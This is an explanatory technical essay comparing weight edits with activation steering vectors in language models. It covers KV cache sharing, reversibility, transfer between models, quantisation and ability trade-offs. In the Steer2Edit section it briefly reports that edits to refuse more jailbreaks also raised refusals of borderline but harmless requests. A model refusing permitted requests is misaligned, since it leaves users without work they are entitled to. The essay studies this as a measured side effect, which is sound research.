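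A steering vector added after layer 10 changes the hidden states that layer 11 receives, which changes the keys and values computed in layer 11 and every later layer. If another customer's request reuses these cached keys and values, part of the first customer's edit carries over, even if the software applies only the second customer's vector from then on.

LoRA has the same problem. An adapter on the key or value matrices changes the cache directly, and one on other matrices changes the inputs to later layers. Only an edit that acts after the last layer's keys and values have been computed leaves the whole cache unchanged.

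vLLM avoids the conflict for LoRA. It divides the cache into blocks and gives each one an identifier, which it calculates from the block's tokens and all the tokens before them. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* explains that the identifier also includes the adapter's ID, so a request can reuse a block only if it has the same text and the same adapter.

vLLM's documentation gives examples of what the identifier includes, and steering vectors aren't among them. Blum and colleagues list the problem as a limitation of ORIGAMI, which can't yet run different applications on requests that share a prefix cache. A host could work around it with vLLM's "cache salt", an extra value that limits reuse to requests with the same salt. vLLM offers the salt to protect privacy, but the host could use a different one for each combination of vector, layer and strength. The host would also need a new salt whenever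 it switched an edit on or off, because blocks computed under the old setting could still be in the cache.

Keeping the caches separate is safe but uses a lot of memory. The 2,000 shared tokens take up 262 MB of KV cache in the company's model. Separate copies for all 100 customers take up 26 GB, which is more than the model and about 1,000 times as much as the steering vectors. The engine can delete a customer's unused copy, but then it has to process the 2,000 tokens again when that customer returns.

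In *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters*, Rajput (2026) tested what happens if a host shares the base model's cache anyway, using Qwen3 1.7B with one adapter for maths and one for answering questions about a text. The base model processed all of the prompt except its last token, and the adapter took over from there. With an 8,000-token prompt, the first token arrived in 30 milliseconds instead of 486, not counting the 417 milliseconds it took to build the shared cache once.

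Accuracy on maths problems fell from 54.4% to 49.8%. With a second adapter, trained from a different random start, it fell by only 0.8 points, which could be due to chance. On questions about a text, the score didn't fall with 700-token prompts, but it dropped 6.6 points with 2,000 tokens and 4.5 with 8,000. The adapters kept most of their benefit, still scoring far better than the base model alone. Rajput didn't test reusing a cache built with another customer's adapter, which could also carry over that customer's behaviour.

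The host can share the cache exactly if every edit begins after the shared text. Activated LoRA does this with adapters that apply only to the tokens after a chosen trigger sequence. Li, Greenewald and colleagues added it to vLLM in *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (2025). It produced answers up to 58 times faster than standard adapters, which had to process the context again. They timed answers of only 16 tokens, so the speedup would be smaller for longer ones. Activated LoRA adapters need special training and a higher rank, and they do slightly worse on some complex tasks, including some with answers longer than one token.

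Steering vectors need no special training to work this way. Contrastive activation addition adds its vector only after the user's prompt, so the cache for everything before that point is the same for all 100 customers.

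## Can an edit be saved, combined, trained further and moved to another model?

Suppose the company has found an edit that shortens answers. It will want to run the edit on other servers, add a second edit, train the model further and eventually switch to a newer version. Weight edits are easier to share than activation edits but harder to undo, and either kind may stop working when the company changes models.

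### Saving an edit

An edited checkpoint has the same format as the original, so the same software can run it, unless the edit adds a bias term that the architecture doesn't have. Anyone who downloads the checkpoint gets the edited behavior without installing anything extra or even knowing about the edit.

A steering vector is a tiny file, but anyone using it has to know the exact model, layer, token positions and strength, and needs a serving engine that can add the vector.

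A vector saved from layer 10 probably won't work at layer 20, because the same behaviour can correspond to different directions at different layers. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, trained a separate vector at each layer of two models to improve their maths. Vectors at many layers gave similar gains, but by the time an early vector's effect reached a later layer, it was nearly at right angles to the vector trained there.

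The strength means nothing without the model either. Bhandari and Wade (2026), in *Steering Under Compression*, made answer-length vectors for four models and scaled them all to length 1. They then looked for the strengths at which the models still finished their answers normally:

| Model | Average length of the hidden state | Usable strengths | Largest usable strength as a share of that length |
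|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 267 | −40 to 40 | 15% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | −6 to 8 | 85% |
| Mistral 7B | 10.4 | −4 to 4 | 38% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 403 | −200 to 200 | 50% |

A strength of 40 is safe for Qwen but far too high for Llama. The last column shows that dividing by the length of the hidden state doesn't give a common scale, so the company would have to find the safe range again for each model.

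### Undoing and recalling an edit

To undo an activation edit, the host sets its strength to zero. For conversations already under way, the engine also has to recompute the KV cache.

A company that kept the original checkpoint can reverse fine-tuning by loading it again. If it kept ΔW, it can subtract that instead, although rounding may leave tiny differences. Ostermann and colleagues, who compare adaptation methods partly by reversibility, call fine-tuning hard to reverse, which is true for somebody who has only the edited weights.

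Some edits destroy information. In the earlier example with W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and d = (0.6, 0.8), the row dᵀW = (0.6, 1.4) determines how far each output points along d. Removing d completely turns this row into (0, 0), and the original row can't be recovered from the edited matrix. To keep the edit reversible, the company could save the row for every matrix it edits. For the 64 output matrices and the embedding table, that is about 718,000 numbers, or 1.4 MB. A partial removal of strength 0.05 can be reversed without a saved row by dividing the component along d by 0.95.

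None of this helps with copies that other people have downloaded. A downloaded checkpoint runs without contacting its publisher, so the publisher can't switch it off. The publisher can delete the file and release a corrected one, but the old copies keep working, as do any models built from them. A publisher can't recall a released steering vector either, but a host that applies the vector only on its own servers doesn't have this problem.

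If a publisher releases an open-weight model and recommends a vector to add to its activations, users can leave the vector out. A weight edit is already part of the released model, but a user who also has the original checkpoint can find the edit by subtracting the original weights from the edited ones.

### What further training does to a weight edit

Glass and colleagues, whose brevity edit shortened the answers of five instruction-tuned models, also tested whether the edit survives ordinary training. They trained all the weights of the edited models with either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to reproduce example answers, here 262,144 from the OpenOrca dataset. In RLHF, a second model scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. They ran RLHF for about 420 steps on prompts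 from Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset.

The table gives the average answer length in tokens on prompts that asked for a brief summary.

| Model | Original | Edited | Edited, then supervised fine-tuning | Edited, then RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.2 | 53.2 | 53.2 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 169.8 | 85.1 | 70.2 | 77.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 129.6 | 76.0 | 64.3 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3 14B | 30.8 | 17.1 | 26.8 | 15.3 |
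| SOLAR 10.7B | 126.5 | 72.1 | 128.2 | 74.5 |
| Mean | 107.8 | 60.7 | 68.6 | 59.4 |

In all five models, the edit's effect was nearly as large after RLHF as before, or larger. RLHF also shortened the answers of unedited models, but only to 95.9 tokens on average, so the edit accounts for most of the difference.

After supervised fine-tuning, the models kept 73% of the effect on average, but results varied widely. The three Llama models kept all of it, Qwen kept 29%, and SOLAR returned to its original answer length. Two of the Llama models gave even shorter answers than before. The training data alone may have caused that, but we can't tell because the paper doesn't report how supervised fine-tuning changed the answer length of unedited models.

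Another edit, which affects refusals, lost 69% of its effect on average under supervised fine-tuning and 2% under RLHF. About 0.1% of the OpenOrca examples directly opposed this edit, while few opposed brevity. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so the results don't show that RLHF preserves edits better in general.

### How behaviour can return while the edit stays

Further training left the edits themselves almost unchanged. Across all 20 runs, it reversed an average of 0.4% of the change in strength that the edits had made along their directions.

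In the small matrix example, further training can make the layer write along d again, in response to different inputs, without undoing the edit. Undoing it would mean restoring the row (0.6, 1.4). Suppose training instead adds (0.14, −0.06), which is at right angles to the old row. The input (0.6, 1.4), which gave a component of 2.32 along d before the edit, still gives 0, but the input (1, 0) now gives 0.14.

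In the runs where the researchers could compare the new row with the old one, the two were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071 (0 would be an exact right angle). Training changed the weights along d by only about 1.2% of their original strength in that direction, although this was still 2.9 times as much as along a random direction.

Such a small change probably can't restore a behaviour by itself, but training can produce the same result in other ways. For example, it could make the end token less likely through a direction other than d, or through the query and key matrices, which the edit never changed. Glass and colleagues think something like this happens, but they didn't identify the mechanism or test whether steering along d would still work afterwards.

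The company therefore has to check an edit by measuring answer lengths after every round of training, not by looking for the edit in the weights. It would be safer to keep the unedited checkpoint, train that, and then find a new direction and store it as the last step. The equivalent for an activation edit is to recompute the vector after training.

Fact edits are also fragile under later fine-tuning, according to *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025). Editing mainly changed activations from the edited layer upwards, while fine-tuning changed them across a wider range of layers. This could weaken a ROME edit without changing the edited matrix. The edit responds to a particular key, and if training changes the layers below, the subject's name may no longer produce that key.

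### Adding edits together

Now suppose the company also wants a formal tone. If it has a task vector for each trait, it can add both to the base model:

W + s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂,

where s₁ and s₂ set the strengths. A negative strength suppresses a trait. Within one matrix the effects add up exactly, because (ΔW₁ + ΔW₂)z = ΔW₁z + ΔW₂z. Across the whole model they don't, because each edit changes the inputs that the other receives in higher layers.

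Steering vectors are even simpler to add, since two vectors for the same layer sum to one vector of the same dimension. But the two may interfere with each other. If the formality vector has a cosine similarity of −0.3 with the brevity vector, perhaps because formal answers tend to be longer, adding both at equal length cancels 30% of the push towards brevity. Ostermann and colleagues list such interference among the open problems of steering, along with conflicting goals and sensitivity to strength. They cite a study of task vectors as evidence that steering edits can be combined, but task vectors are weight edits.

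Kunda and colleagues compared the two approaches. They trained LoRA adapters for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and pompous language. They tried every combination of styles on three small models (Qwen2.5-VL-3B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 4 E2B), with 100 answers per combination. Classifiers checked whether each requested style appeared.

| Method | Requested styles that appeared |
|---|---|
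| Adapters added together | 78.2% |
| Adapters combined with HeRD-Merging | 79.9% |
| First-order steering, from the added adapters | 42.6% |
| First-order steering, from HeRD-Merging | 46.4% |
| Linear-AcT, the best earlier steering method | 30.3% |
| Contrastive activation addition | 27.4% |

Simply adding the weights worked surprisingly well. TIES, a popular merging method that keeps only the largest 20% of the changes and resolves conflicts between their signs, reached only 60.9%.

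### First-order steering

First-order steering tries to get some of this advantage for steering vectors by deriving them from the adapters. Think of each strength sₖ as a dial that is set to 0 in the base model. Turning it up slightly changes the hidden state h at a given layer by about sₖ times the derivative ∂h/∂sₖ. That derivative is a vector of the same size as h, so the software can use it as a steering vector. With several dials,

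h(s) ≈ h(0) + s₁v₁ + s₂v₂ + …

The derivative differs from one prompt to the next, so the researchers average it over many prompts to get a fixed vector vₖ.

The error has two sources, the interaction between edits and their strength, and a tiny model shows both. One edit acts on the first layer with strength s₁ and another acts on the second with strength s₂, so an input x becomes (1 + 0.2s₁)(1 + 0.2s₂)x. For x = 1, the derivative of the output with respect to each strength is 0.2 when both strengths are zero. With both strengths at 1, adding the vectors gives an estimate of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.40, while the true value is 1.44. The 0.04 error comes from the interaction between the edits. Doubling both strengths quadruples the error to 0.16.

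The error bound generalises this. The error of the approximation for a given prompt is at most

½ · K · ‖s‖²,

where ‖s‖ is the combined size of the strengths. K measures how strongly the edits curve the response, using the largest second derivatives of each number in the hidden state, summed over all of them. In the tiny model, the bound is 0.057 when both strengths are 1, slightly above the true error of 0.04.

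The other error comes from averaging. For x = 3 the derivatives are 0.6, so a vector averaged over x = 1 and x = 3 would be 0.4, which is wrong for both. A second bound limits this error, and that bound grows with how much the prompts differ and how quickly the derivative changes between them.

HeRD-Merging prepares the adapters for the conversion by adding a small correction matrix for each combination of edits, then adjusting the size of the corrections to keep the curvature low. Calculating K for a real model would take too much compute, so the method uses approximations that are easier to calculate as penalties. The bounds apply to hidden states, not behaviour, so a small error doesn't guarantee that the answer will contain bullet points.

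The average in the table depends heavily on Qwen. With HeRD-Merging, first-order steering beat the best earlier method by 39.3 percentage points on Qwen, but by only 3.3 on Mistral and 0.7 on Gemma. On Gemma, it produced analogies in 0.5% of the answers that should have had them, compared with 61.5% for the merged adapters.

The comparison in the table also favors the merged adapters, because they acted at every layer and the steering vectors acted at only one. Steering at every layer raised the Qwen score from 64.7% to 81.2% but lowered the Mistral score from 42.5% to 35.4%. The average across the three models was then about 50%, still well below the 80% for merged weights.

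These scores pool results for single styles, pairs and all three together, so they don't show how much each method loses when it has to combine edits. They also don't show whether the answers were good, because the classifiers checked only for the styles. First-order steering requires trained adapters, so it lacks the short preparation time that makes steering vectors attractive. It suits a host that already has adapters and wants to serve smaller edits.

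### Why matching dimensions are not enough

A vector of 4,096 numbers can be added to the hidden states of any model where they have 4,096 numbers, but it may have a different effect in each model. Suppose brevity corresponds to the direction (1, 0) in a model with two-number hidden states. Swapping the two numbers everywhere in the model, with matching changes to every matrix, produces a new model that gives exactly the same answers. Brevity is now (0, 1), so adding (1, 0) changes something else. Weight differences have the same problem, because the neurons in a feed-forward block can also be in any order.

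Edits often transfer between models that share an ancestor, because such models usually keep the same internal arrangement. *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer* (Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) took the difference between Llama 3.0 8B and its instruction-tuned version and added it to the base version of Llama 3.1 8B. The 3.1 model's score for following instructions rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, above the 80.5% of Meta's own instruction-tuned Llama 3.1. On a set of harder maths problems it scored only 29.9%, against 50.3% for Meta's version. The update carried over the skills from Llama 3.0's fine-tuning, but not the improvements Meta had made since.

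A shared ancestor isn't always enough either. The same researchers fine-tuned five checkpoints of the same shape from a single training run of OLMo 2 7B on maths, then swapped the updates between them. The last checkpoint scored 65.5% on school maths problems before fine-tuning and 75.5% after. Applying the update from the checkpoint just before it instead raised the score to 77.1%, but applying the one from the earliest checkpoint cut it to 19.6%. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best when the two models are linearly connected, meaning that any model on the straight line between their weights also performs well.

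For versions that are further apart, some methods align the models before transferring the edit. *Bilinear Coordinate Alignment for Training-Free Task-Vector Transfer* (2026) matches the activations and gradients of the two models, using one forward and one backward pass on a small set of examples. *Update Your Transformer to the Latest Release* (2025) transfers fine-tuning to a new version without training or extra data.

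### Steering vectors in related models

Sinii and colleagues trained maths vectors for all layers at once, then moved them between models with the same width and depth. The table shows each model's gain from the moved vectors as a share of its gain from its own vectors.

| Receiving model | Vectors from the base model | From the instruction-tuned model | From the maths model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 100% | 36% | 74% |
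| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 55% | 100% | −34% |
| Qwen2.5 Math 7B | 32% | 5% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 28% | – |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 74% | 100% | – |

Most of the transfers helped, but one made the model perform worse than it did with no vector. Vectors also transferred better from a base model to its instruction-tuned version than the reverse. If the company fine-tunes its model, the old brevity vector may therefore keep only part of its effect.

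Moving a vector to a model of a different width requires a matrix that converts one model's hidden states into the other's. *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (2025) uses one to steer Llama 3 8B with vectors from the 1B and 3B models, and most of them had similar effects to the originals. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) reports some near-total failures between two sizes of Gemma 2. On the 2B model, a vector involving Czech worked in 42% of cases when it came from that model and in 2% when it came from the 9B model. Vectors involving languages that are more common in training text transferred better.

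These transfers are all within one model family. Moving a vector from Llama to Qwen would be harder, since the two also divide text into different tokens. The company would do better to keep the pairs of prompts it used to make the vector. They are plain text, so it can run them through any open-weight model and make a new vector in minutes.

### Quantised copies

Many companies run quantised models, which store each weight in 8 or 4 bits instead of 16. Steering vectors seem to change little under quantisation. Bhandari and Wade computed vectors separately at each precision and compared them with the 16-bit vectors. Cosine similarities were 0.989 to 0.998 at 8 bits and 0.945 to 0.990 at 4 bits.

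*One Vector or Many?* (Makarov, 2026) tested vectors computed on 16-bit models on 4-bit quantised copies of those models. The vectors were meant to reduce toxic text, and the two models had about 2 billion parameters each. The 16-bit vectors did not leave significantly more toxicity than vectors computed on the 4-bit copies, though the uncertainty in the results allows for up to 14% more.

Quantisation can change the model more than the edit does. Quantising Mistral 7B to 4 bits cut its accuracy on maths problems from 54.5% to 36.5% before Bhandari and Wade applied any steering.

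Quantising an edited model rounds its weights, which can erase the edit. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, so the steps between them are 17 times as wide as with 8 bits. According to *CACHE-UK* (2026), quantisation erases a rank-one edit if every change is smaller than one step. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) warns that small changes spread over many weights can also disappear, so its method concentrates larger changes in a few layers.

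The rule in *CACHE-UK* is too strict, because a small change can still push a weight over a rounding boundary. Removing a direction from the company's model changes a typical weight by about 1/64 of its size, or about 1/26 of a 4-bit step. Only a few per cent of the weights would round differently, but each would move by a whole step. If the rounding errors are otherwise random, the quantised model regains only about 12% of the output that the edit removed.

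In *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026), an edit that makes a model forget chosen material also survived quantisation to 4 bits. The edited model's score on a forgetting benchmark fell from 0.770 to 0.748. Quantising the model before editing it gave 0.751, so the order made little difference.

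## Which gives better control for the same loss of general ability?

An edit that takes little compute to run and is easy to save can still be a bad choice if it makes the model worse at its job. If the company turns up its brevity edit, answers get shorter, but eventually they also get less accurate or stop making sense. Comparing a weight edit with an activation edit at one strength each therefore shows little about which gives better control, because the tester may have turned one up further than the other.

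A trade-off curve gives a fairer comparison. The tester runs each edit at several strengths and plots the target behaviour against general ability. The better edit produces more of the target behaviour at the same level of general ability.

In one example, *Steer2Edit* tries to make Llama 2 70B Chat refuse more jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safety training. The paper measures ability as average accuracy on school maths, programming and common-sense questions.

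| Edit | Jailbreaks refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| Steering, strength 0.5 | 74.3% | 50.4% |
| Steering, strength 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| Steering, strength 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| Steering, strength 2.0 | 57.7% | 23.0% |
| Steer2Edit (weight edit) | 97.0% | 35.7% |

Raising the steering strength from 1.0 to 1.5 increases refusals by half a point and lowers ability by 10 points. At 2.0, both get worse. The weight-edited model refuses 17.6 points more jailbreaks than the model steered at 1.5, with slightly lower ability. But the table has only one result for the weight edit, so this comparison doesn't help an operator who needs ability of at least 48%.

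### Why stronger edits do damage

Xu and colleagues measured the trade-off with pairs of answers to the same question, one with the target trait and one without. They define preference as the log of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities, and utility as the log-odds that the model gives either answer. If a polite reply has probability 0.03 and a rude one 0.01, preference is ln 3 ≈ 1.1 and utility is ln(0.04/0.96) ≈ −3.2.

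Weight changes, LoRA adapters and steering vectors all produced curves of similar shape. Preference rose in proportion to strength at first and then levelled off. Utility was highest near zero strength and fell as strength moved away from zero in either direction.

Xu and colleagues propose that training keeps hidden states within a limited region, and that the upper layers can't process states far outside it properly. Their formula fits most of the measured curves closely, but the version for preference has nine adjustable numbers, so a close fit to a smooth curve is weak evidence for the explanation.

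### General ability depends on the test

A curve can also look good because the tester measured the wrong abilities. In *How Far Can You Steer?*, Raj (2026) steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including refusal and sycophancy. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj chose the most effective strength that kept the loss of accuracy on three tests of knowledge and common sense within a limit. Raj then tested the chosen settings on new questions.

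With a limit of 1 percentage point, 32 combinations had no usable strength, and only 9 of the other 24 stayed within the limit on the new questions. With a limit of 3 points, 40 of 55 did. But those settings lowered accuracy on school maths, which Raj hadn't used to choose them, by an average of 10.2 points. The maths test had only 64 questions, so the loss was statistically clear in just 14 of the 56 cases.

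The effect on multiple-choice questions didn't always carry over to written answers either. Steering towards hallucination and steering away from it both raised the average hallucination score, from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4. Raj didn't test weight edits, but they could have the same problem. The company would need to test its brevity edit on written answers to real customer questions, including hard ones.

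### How Steer2Edit works

Steer2Edit, published in February 2026, turns steering vectors into weight changes without training. It treats each attention head and feed-forward neuron as a separate component. The company's model has 1,024 heads and 458,752 neurons.

The software first computes a steering vector for the output of every attention and feed-forward block by subtracting one average output from another. To get the vectors for shorter reasoning, the researchers compared the shortest 5% and longest 5% of a model's reasoning on maths problems.

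Let v be the vector for a block and Wᵢ the output matrix of one component in it. For a neuron, Wᵢ is a single column of W_out. The component gets the rank-one change

ΔWᵢ = λᵢ v̂ k̂ᵢᵀ,

where v̂ is an output direction, k̂ᵢ an input direction and λᵢ a strength. The method chooses them in that order:

- **Output direction.** v̂ is the steering vector scaled to length 1. Any other choice would also change the output in directions unrelated to the behaviour.
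- **Input direction.** k̂ᵢ is Wᵢᵀv scaled to length 1. For an input h, the component already writes vᵀWᵢh along the steering vector. This choice makes the edit largest for inputs where that existing contribution is largest, and the researchers prove that it maximises the correlation between the two.
- **Strength.** The software computes gᵢ, the cosine similarity between v and the component's output for its average input. A positive gᵢ means that the component usually pushes towards the behaviour, and a negative one that it pushes against it.

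The strength follows a soft-threshold rule:

λᵢ = sign(gᵢ) · max(|gᵢ| − ρα, 0) / (ρ(1 − α)).

The operator sets ρ and α. A larger ρ gives smaller edits, and a larger α leaves more components unchanged. With ρ = 0.2 and α = 0.8, the threshold is 0.16. A component with gᵢ = 0.10 stays as it is, one with gᵢ = 0.20 gets a strength of 1, and one with gᵢ = −0.30 gets a strength of −3.5. The rule comes from maximising the sum of gᵢλᵢ minus a penalty of ρ(α|λᵢ| + ½(1 − α)λᵢ²) for each component.

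Substituting k̂ᵢ into the update gives ΔWᵢ = (λᵢ/‖Wᵢᵀv̂‖) · v̂v̂ᵀWᵢ. This is the operation used earlier to remove or amplify a direction, except that each component has its own strength λᵢ. For the matrix W = [[1, 1], [0, 1]] and the direction (0.6, 0.8), ‖Wᵀv̂‖ is 1.52, so a strength of 0.76 increases the output along that direction by half. For the input (1, 1), that output rises from 2 to 3.

### What Steer2Edit gained

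The researchers compared Steer2Edit with three activation edits. RepEngineering adds a vector to the output of every block, contrastive activation addition (CAA) adds one at a single layer, and ODESteer adapts its push to the hidden state. At matched general ability, Steer2Edit beat the best of them by these averages:

- 17.2% for refusing jailbreaks, on Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct
- 9.8% for truthfulness, on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B Instruct
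- 12.2% for shortening reasoning, on Qwen3 4B Thinking and OpenMath-Nemotron 7B

The edits still reduced Llama 2 7B Chat's general ability from 35.5% to 28.0%, while raising its refusals of jailbreaks from 49.9% to 88.2%. Refusals of borderline but harmless requests also rose, from 60.1% to 66.4%. When ordinary steering was strong enough to make the model refuse a similar share of these harmless requests (65.8%), the model refused only 60.5% of the jailbreaks.

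The reasoning edit is closest to what the company wants. On competition maths problems, it cut Qwen3's average reasoning from 6,675 tokens to 4,045. The researchers describe accuracy as comparable, but a test of alternative designs suggests a substantial loss on hard questions. One variant, which barely shortened the maths reasoning, scored 67.5% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, while the full method scored 44.4%. The variant's score is only a rough guide to the unedited model's, but a 23-point gap is large enough to take seriously.

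Steer2Edit also had more settings to tune than RepEngineering, which had only its strength to vary. The researchers first searched up to 125 combinations of three settings for Steer2Edit, then refined the search for each model. Some of Steer2Edit's measured gain may come from this extra tuning.

### Does the gain come from the weights?

The weight edit's advantage has to come from which components the method edits, how strongly, and for which inputs. It can't come from storing the edit in the weights, because software could add the same amounts to the components' outputs while the model runs.

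Results for other weight edits in the study support this. Fine-tuning on examples of the target behaviour gave a trade-off similar to that of steering, and rank-1 LoRA adapters had little effect. AlphaEdit, a method designed for changing facts, raised the refusal rate of Llama 2 7B Chat only from 49.9% to 50.3%.

Steer2Edit also reports tests that changed one part of the method at a time and scored each version from 0 to 1 for the target behaviour and for ability, averaged over the three tasks. The full method scored 0.79 for behaviour and 0.54 for ability. Basing the input direction on the average input alone, which made the edit depend less on what the model was processing, barely changed the behaviour score (0.76) but lowered ability to 0.41. Removing the threshold, so that nearly every component changed, lowered behaviour to 0.35 and ability to 0.22. On Gemma 2 2B, however, the version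 without a threshold did slightly better than the full method.

Activation edits can choose components too. The researchers tested two that do, inference-time intervention (ITI), which shifts selected attention heads, and AUSteer, which rescales selected numbers in the hidden states:

| Method on Llama 2 7B Chat | Jailbreaks refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 49.9% | 35.5% |
| ITI | 70.5% | 27.2% |
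| AUSteer, balanced setting | 77.2% | 30.2% |
| AUSteer, strongest setting | 87.5% | 16.0% |
| Steer2Edit | 88.2% | 28.0% |

AUSteer comes closer to Steer2Edit than ITI does, but still scores 11 points lower at roughly similar general ability. As the researchers point out, each method selected its own components, so the test doesn't show whether the gap comes from the form of the edit or the choice of components. A cleaner test would apply an activation edit to the same components as Steer2Edit, at the same strengths, and replace only the input-dependent push with a constant one.

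The best places to edit also varied with the task. Refusal and truthfulness depended mainly on a few attention heads, while shortening the model's reasoning required changes to many neurons across many layers. The two baselines that steered a single layer barely shortened the reasoning.

### AxBench: prompting as a baseline

All these comparisons leave out the simplest alternative, asking the model for what you want. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a benchmark that tests whether a method can make a model bring a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions.

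AxBench used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. For each concept, it used five instructions to choose the best of 14 steering strengths and another five for testing. A language model scored every answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared, whether the answer followed the instruction, and whether it was fluent. The final score is the harmonic mean of these three scores, so a zero on any of them makes it zero. For the prompting baseline, another language model wrote a prompt for each concept.

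| Method | What it changes | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Input text | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | Activations, with training | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.741 |
| Full fine-tuning | Weights | 0.68 | – | 0.676 |
| LoRA | Weights | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | Activations, with training | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.543 |
| Difference of averages | Activations | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.239 |
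| Sparse autoencoder feature | Activations | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.165 |

Prompting scored highest overall because of its results on the larger model. On the smaller one, LoReFT matched it. LoReFT is a form of ReFT, so it edits activations, although Wu and colleagues group it with fine-tuning. It scored higher than both weight edits. The large gap is between methods that train on examples of the desired answers and the simple vectors that most people mean by steering. The score for full fine-tuning is less certain because it was tested on only 20 concepts and one model.

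The task suits prompting because instruction-tuned models are trained extensively to mention a subject on request. The benchmark also measures side effects only within the steered answers, so a method could score well and still make the model worse at maths.

### What later methods have changed

Xu and colleagues ran the most direct test of weights against activations. They applied a weight change, a LoRA adapter and a steering vector at the same layer of each model, and trained all three with the same objectives. One objective was ordinary fine-tuning. RePS trains on preferences between answers, and their own method, SPLIT, widens the gap between answers with and without the concept while keeping both kinds likely. The scores are for ten AxBench concepts, again from 0 to 2:

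| Objective | Gemma 2 9B: weights | LoRA | Vector | Qwen2.5 7B: weights | LoRA | Vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 1.45 | 1.52 | 1.45 | 1.13 | 1.32 | 1.58 |
| RePS | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.56 | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.64 |
| SPLIT | 1.62 | 1.64 | 1.65 | 1.43 | 1.64 | 1.65 |
| Difference of averages, no training | – | – | 1.06 | – | – | 1.00 |

A trained vector roughly matched the weight edits on Gemma and matched or beat them on Qwen. Training the vector made a much bigger difference than moving the edit into the weights. For a single trait at a single layer, the company therefore has good reason to train its vector but little reason to expect better control from a weight edit.

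These scores don't show that steering now works better than prompting. Xu and colleagues didn't include a prompting baseline, and their LoRA adapter scored 1.52 while AxBench's scored 0.60 with the same model and layer, so their results aren't comparable with AxBench's. In July 2025, *On representation steering*, by AxBench's lead author, still reported lower scores on the benchmark for the newer steering methods than for prompting.

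Sparse autoencoders have improved since then. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) brought them close to AxBench's LoRA score by using labelled examples to select and name the features. Their original scores were low partly because the features were badly labelled. But LoRA itself scored well below prompting.

Which kind of edit works better may also depend on the property being controlled. *Where to Edit?* reports that in protein language models, which generate amino-acid sequences instead of text, weight edits worked better for controlling some biochemical properties and sparse-autoencoder edits for others.

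### Editing facts

Facts are a harder case for weight edits. Ren and colleagues argue in a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 that even a small, local change can damage knowledge and reasoning unrelated to the edited fact.

Their theory starts from how unevenly hidden states vary. They collect a layer's hidden states for n samples and use singular value decomposition to find the directions along which these vary most and least. In layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B, the largest singular value was 505 and the smallest 0.00012. If an edit moves the hidden state by c along a direction with singular value σ, the relative change is

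R = √n · |c| / σ.

Suppose hidden states typically have a size of 10 along one direction and 0.01 along another. An edit that adds 0.1 to both changes the first by 1% and makes the second about ten times its usual size. If further edits shift the hidden states in the same way, the distortion grows in proportion to the number of edits. Later layers then receive hidden states with a different geometry from those they were trained on, and Ren and colleagues think this is how the damage spreads to reasoning.

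The last step is the weakest, because a large relative change is harmless if later layers don't respond to that direction. Ren and colleagues accept that a high R doesn't by itself mean failure. They found that higher values went with worse results for ROME, with correlations of −0.86 to −0.91, but found no significant correlation for AlphaEdit. The ROME correlation doesn't show that distortion causes damage, since both can grow as edits accumulate.

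The experiments are stronger evidence than the theory. Ren and colleagues tested 11 editing methods on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, with single edits and with long sequences of edits. The models answered in free text, and another language model judged the answers. The tests included the edited questions, reworded versions of them, unrelated questions, and questions that required reasoning from the new fact. For example, after an edit that moves the Space Needle to Paris, one could ask which country it is in.

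| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Edited question | Reworded | Unrelated | Reasoning from the fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 3% | 3% | 15.5% | 4.4% |
| ROME, one edit | 36% | 42% | 3% | 18.0% |
| ROME, sequence | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| AlphaEdit, one edit | 43% | 24% | 13.5% | 8.9% |
| AlphaEdit, sequence | 46% | 35% | 8% | 7.6% |
| SCR (retrieved text), sequence | 90% | 90% | 15.5% | 45.3% |

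A single ROME edit made answers to unrelated questions worse. In separate reasoning tests, accuracy fell by 2.7 points after ten ROME edits and to nearly zero after 100. MEND, which trains a network to predict weight changes, reduced accuracy to zero after ten edits.

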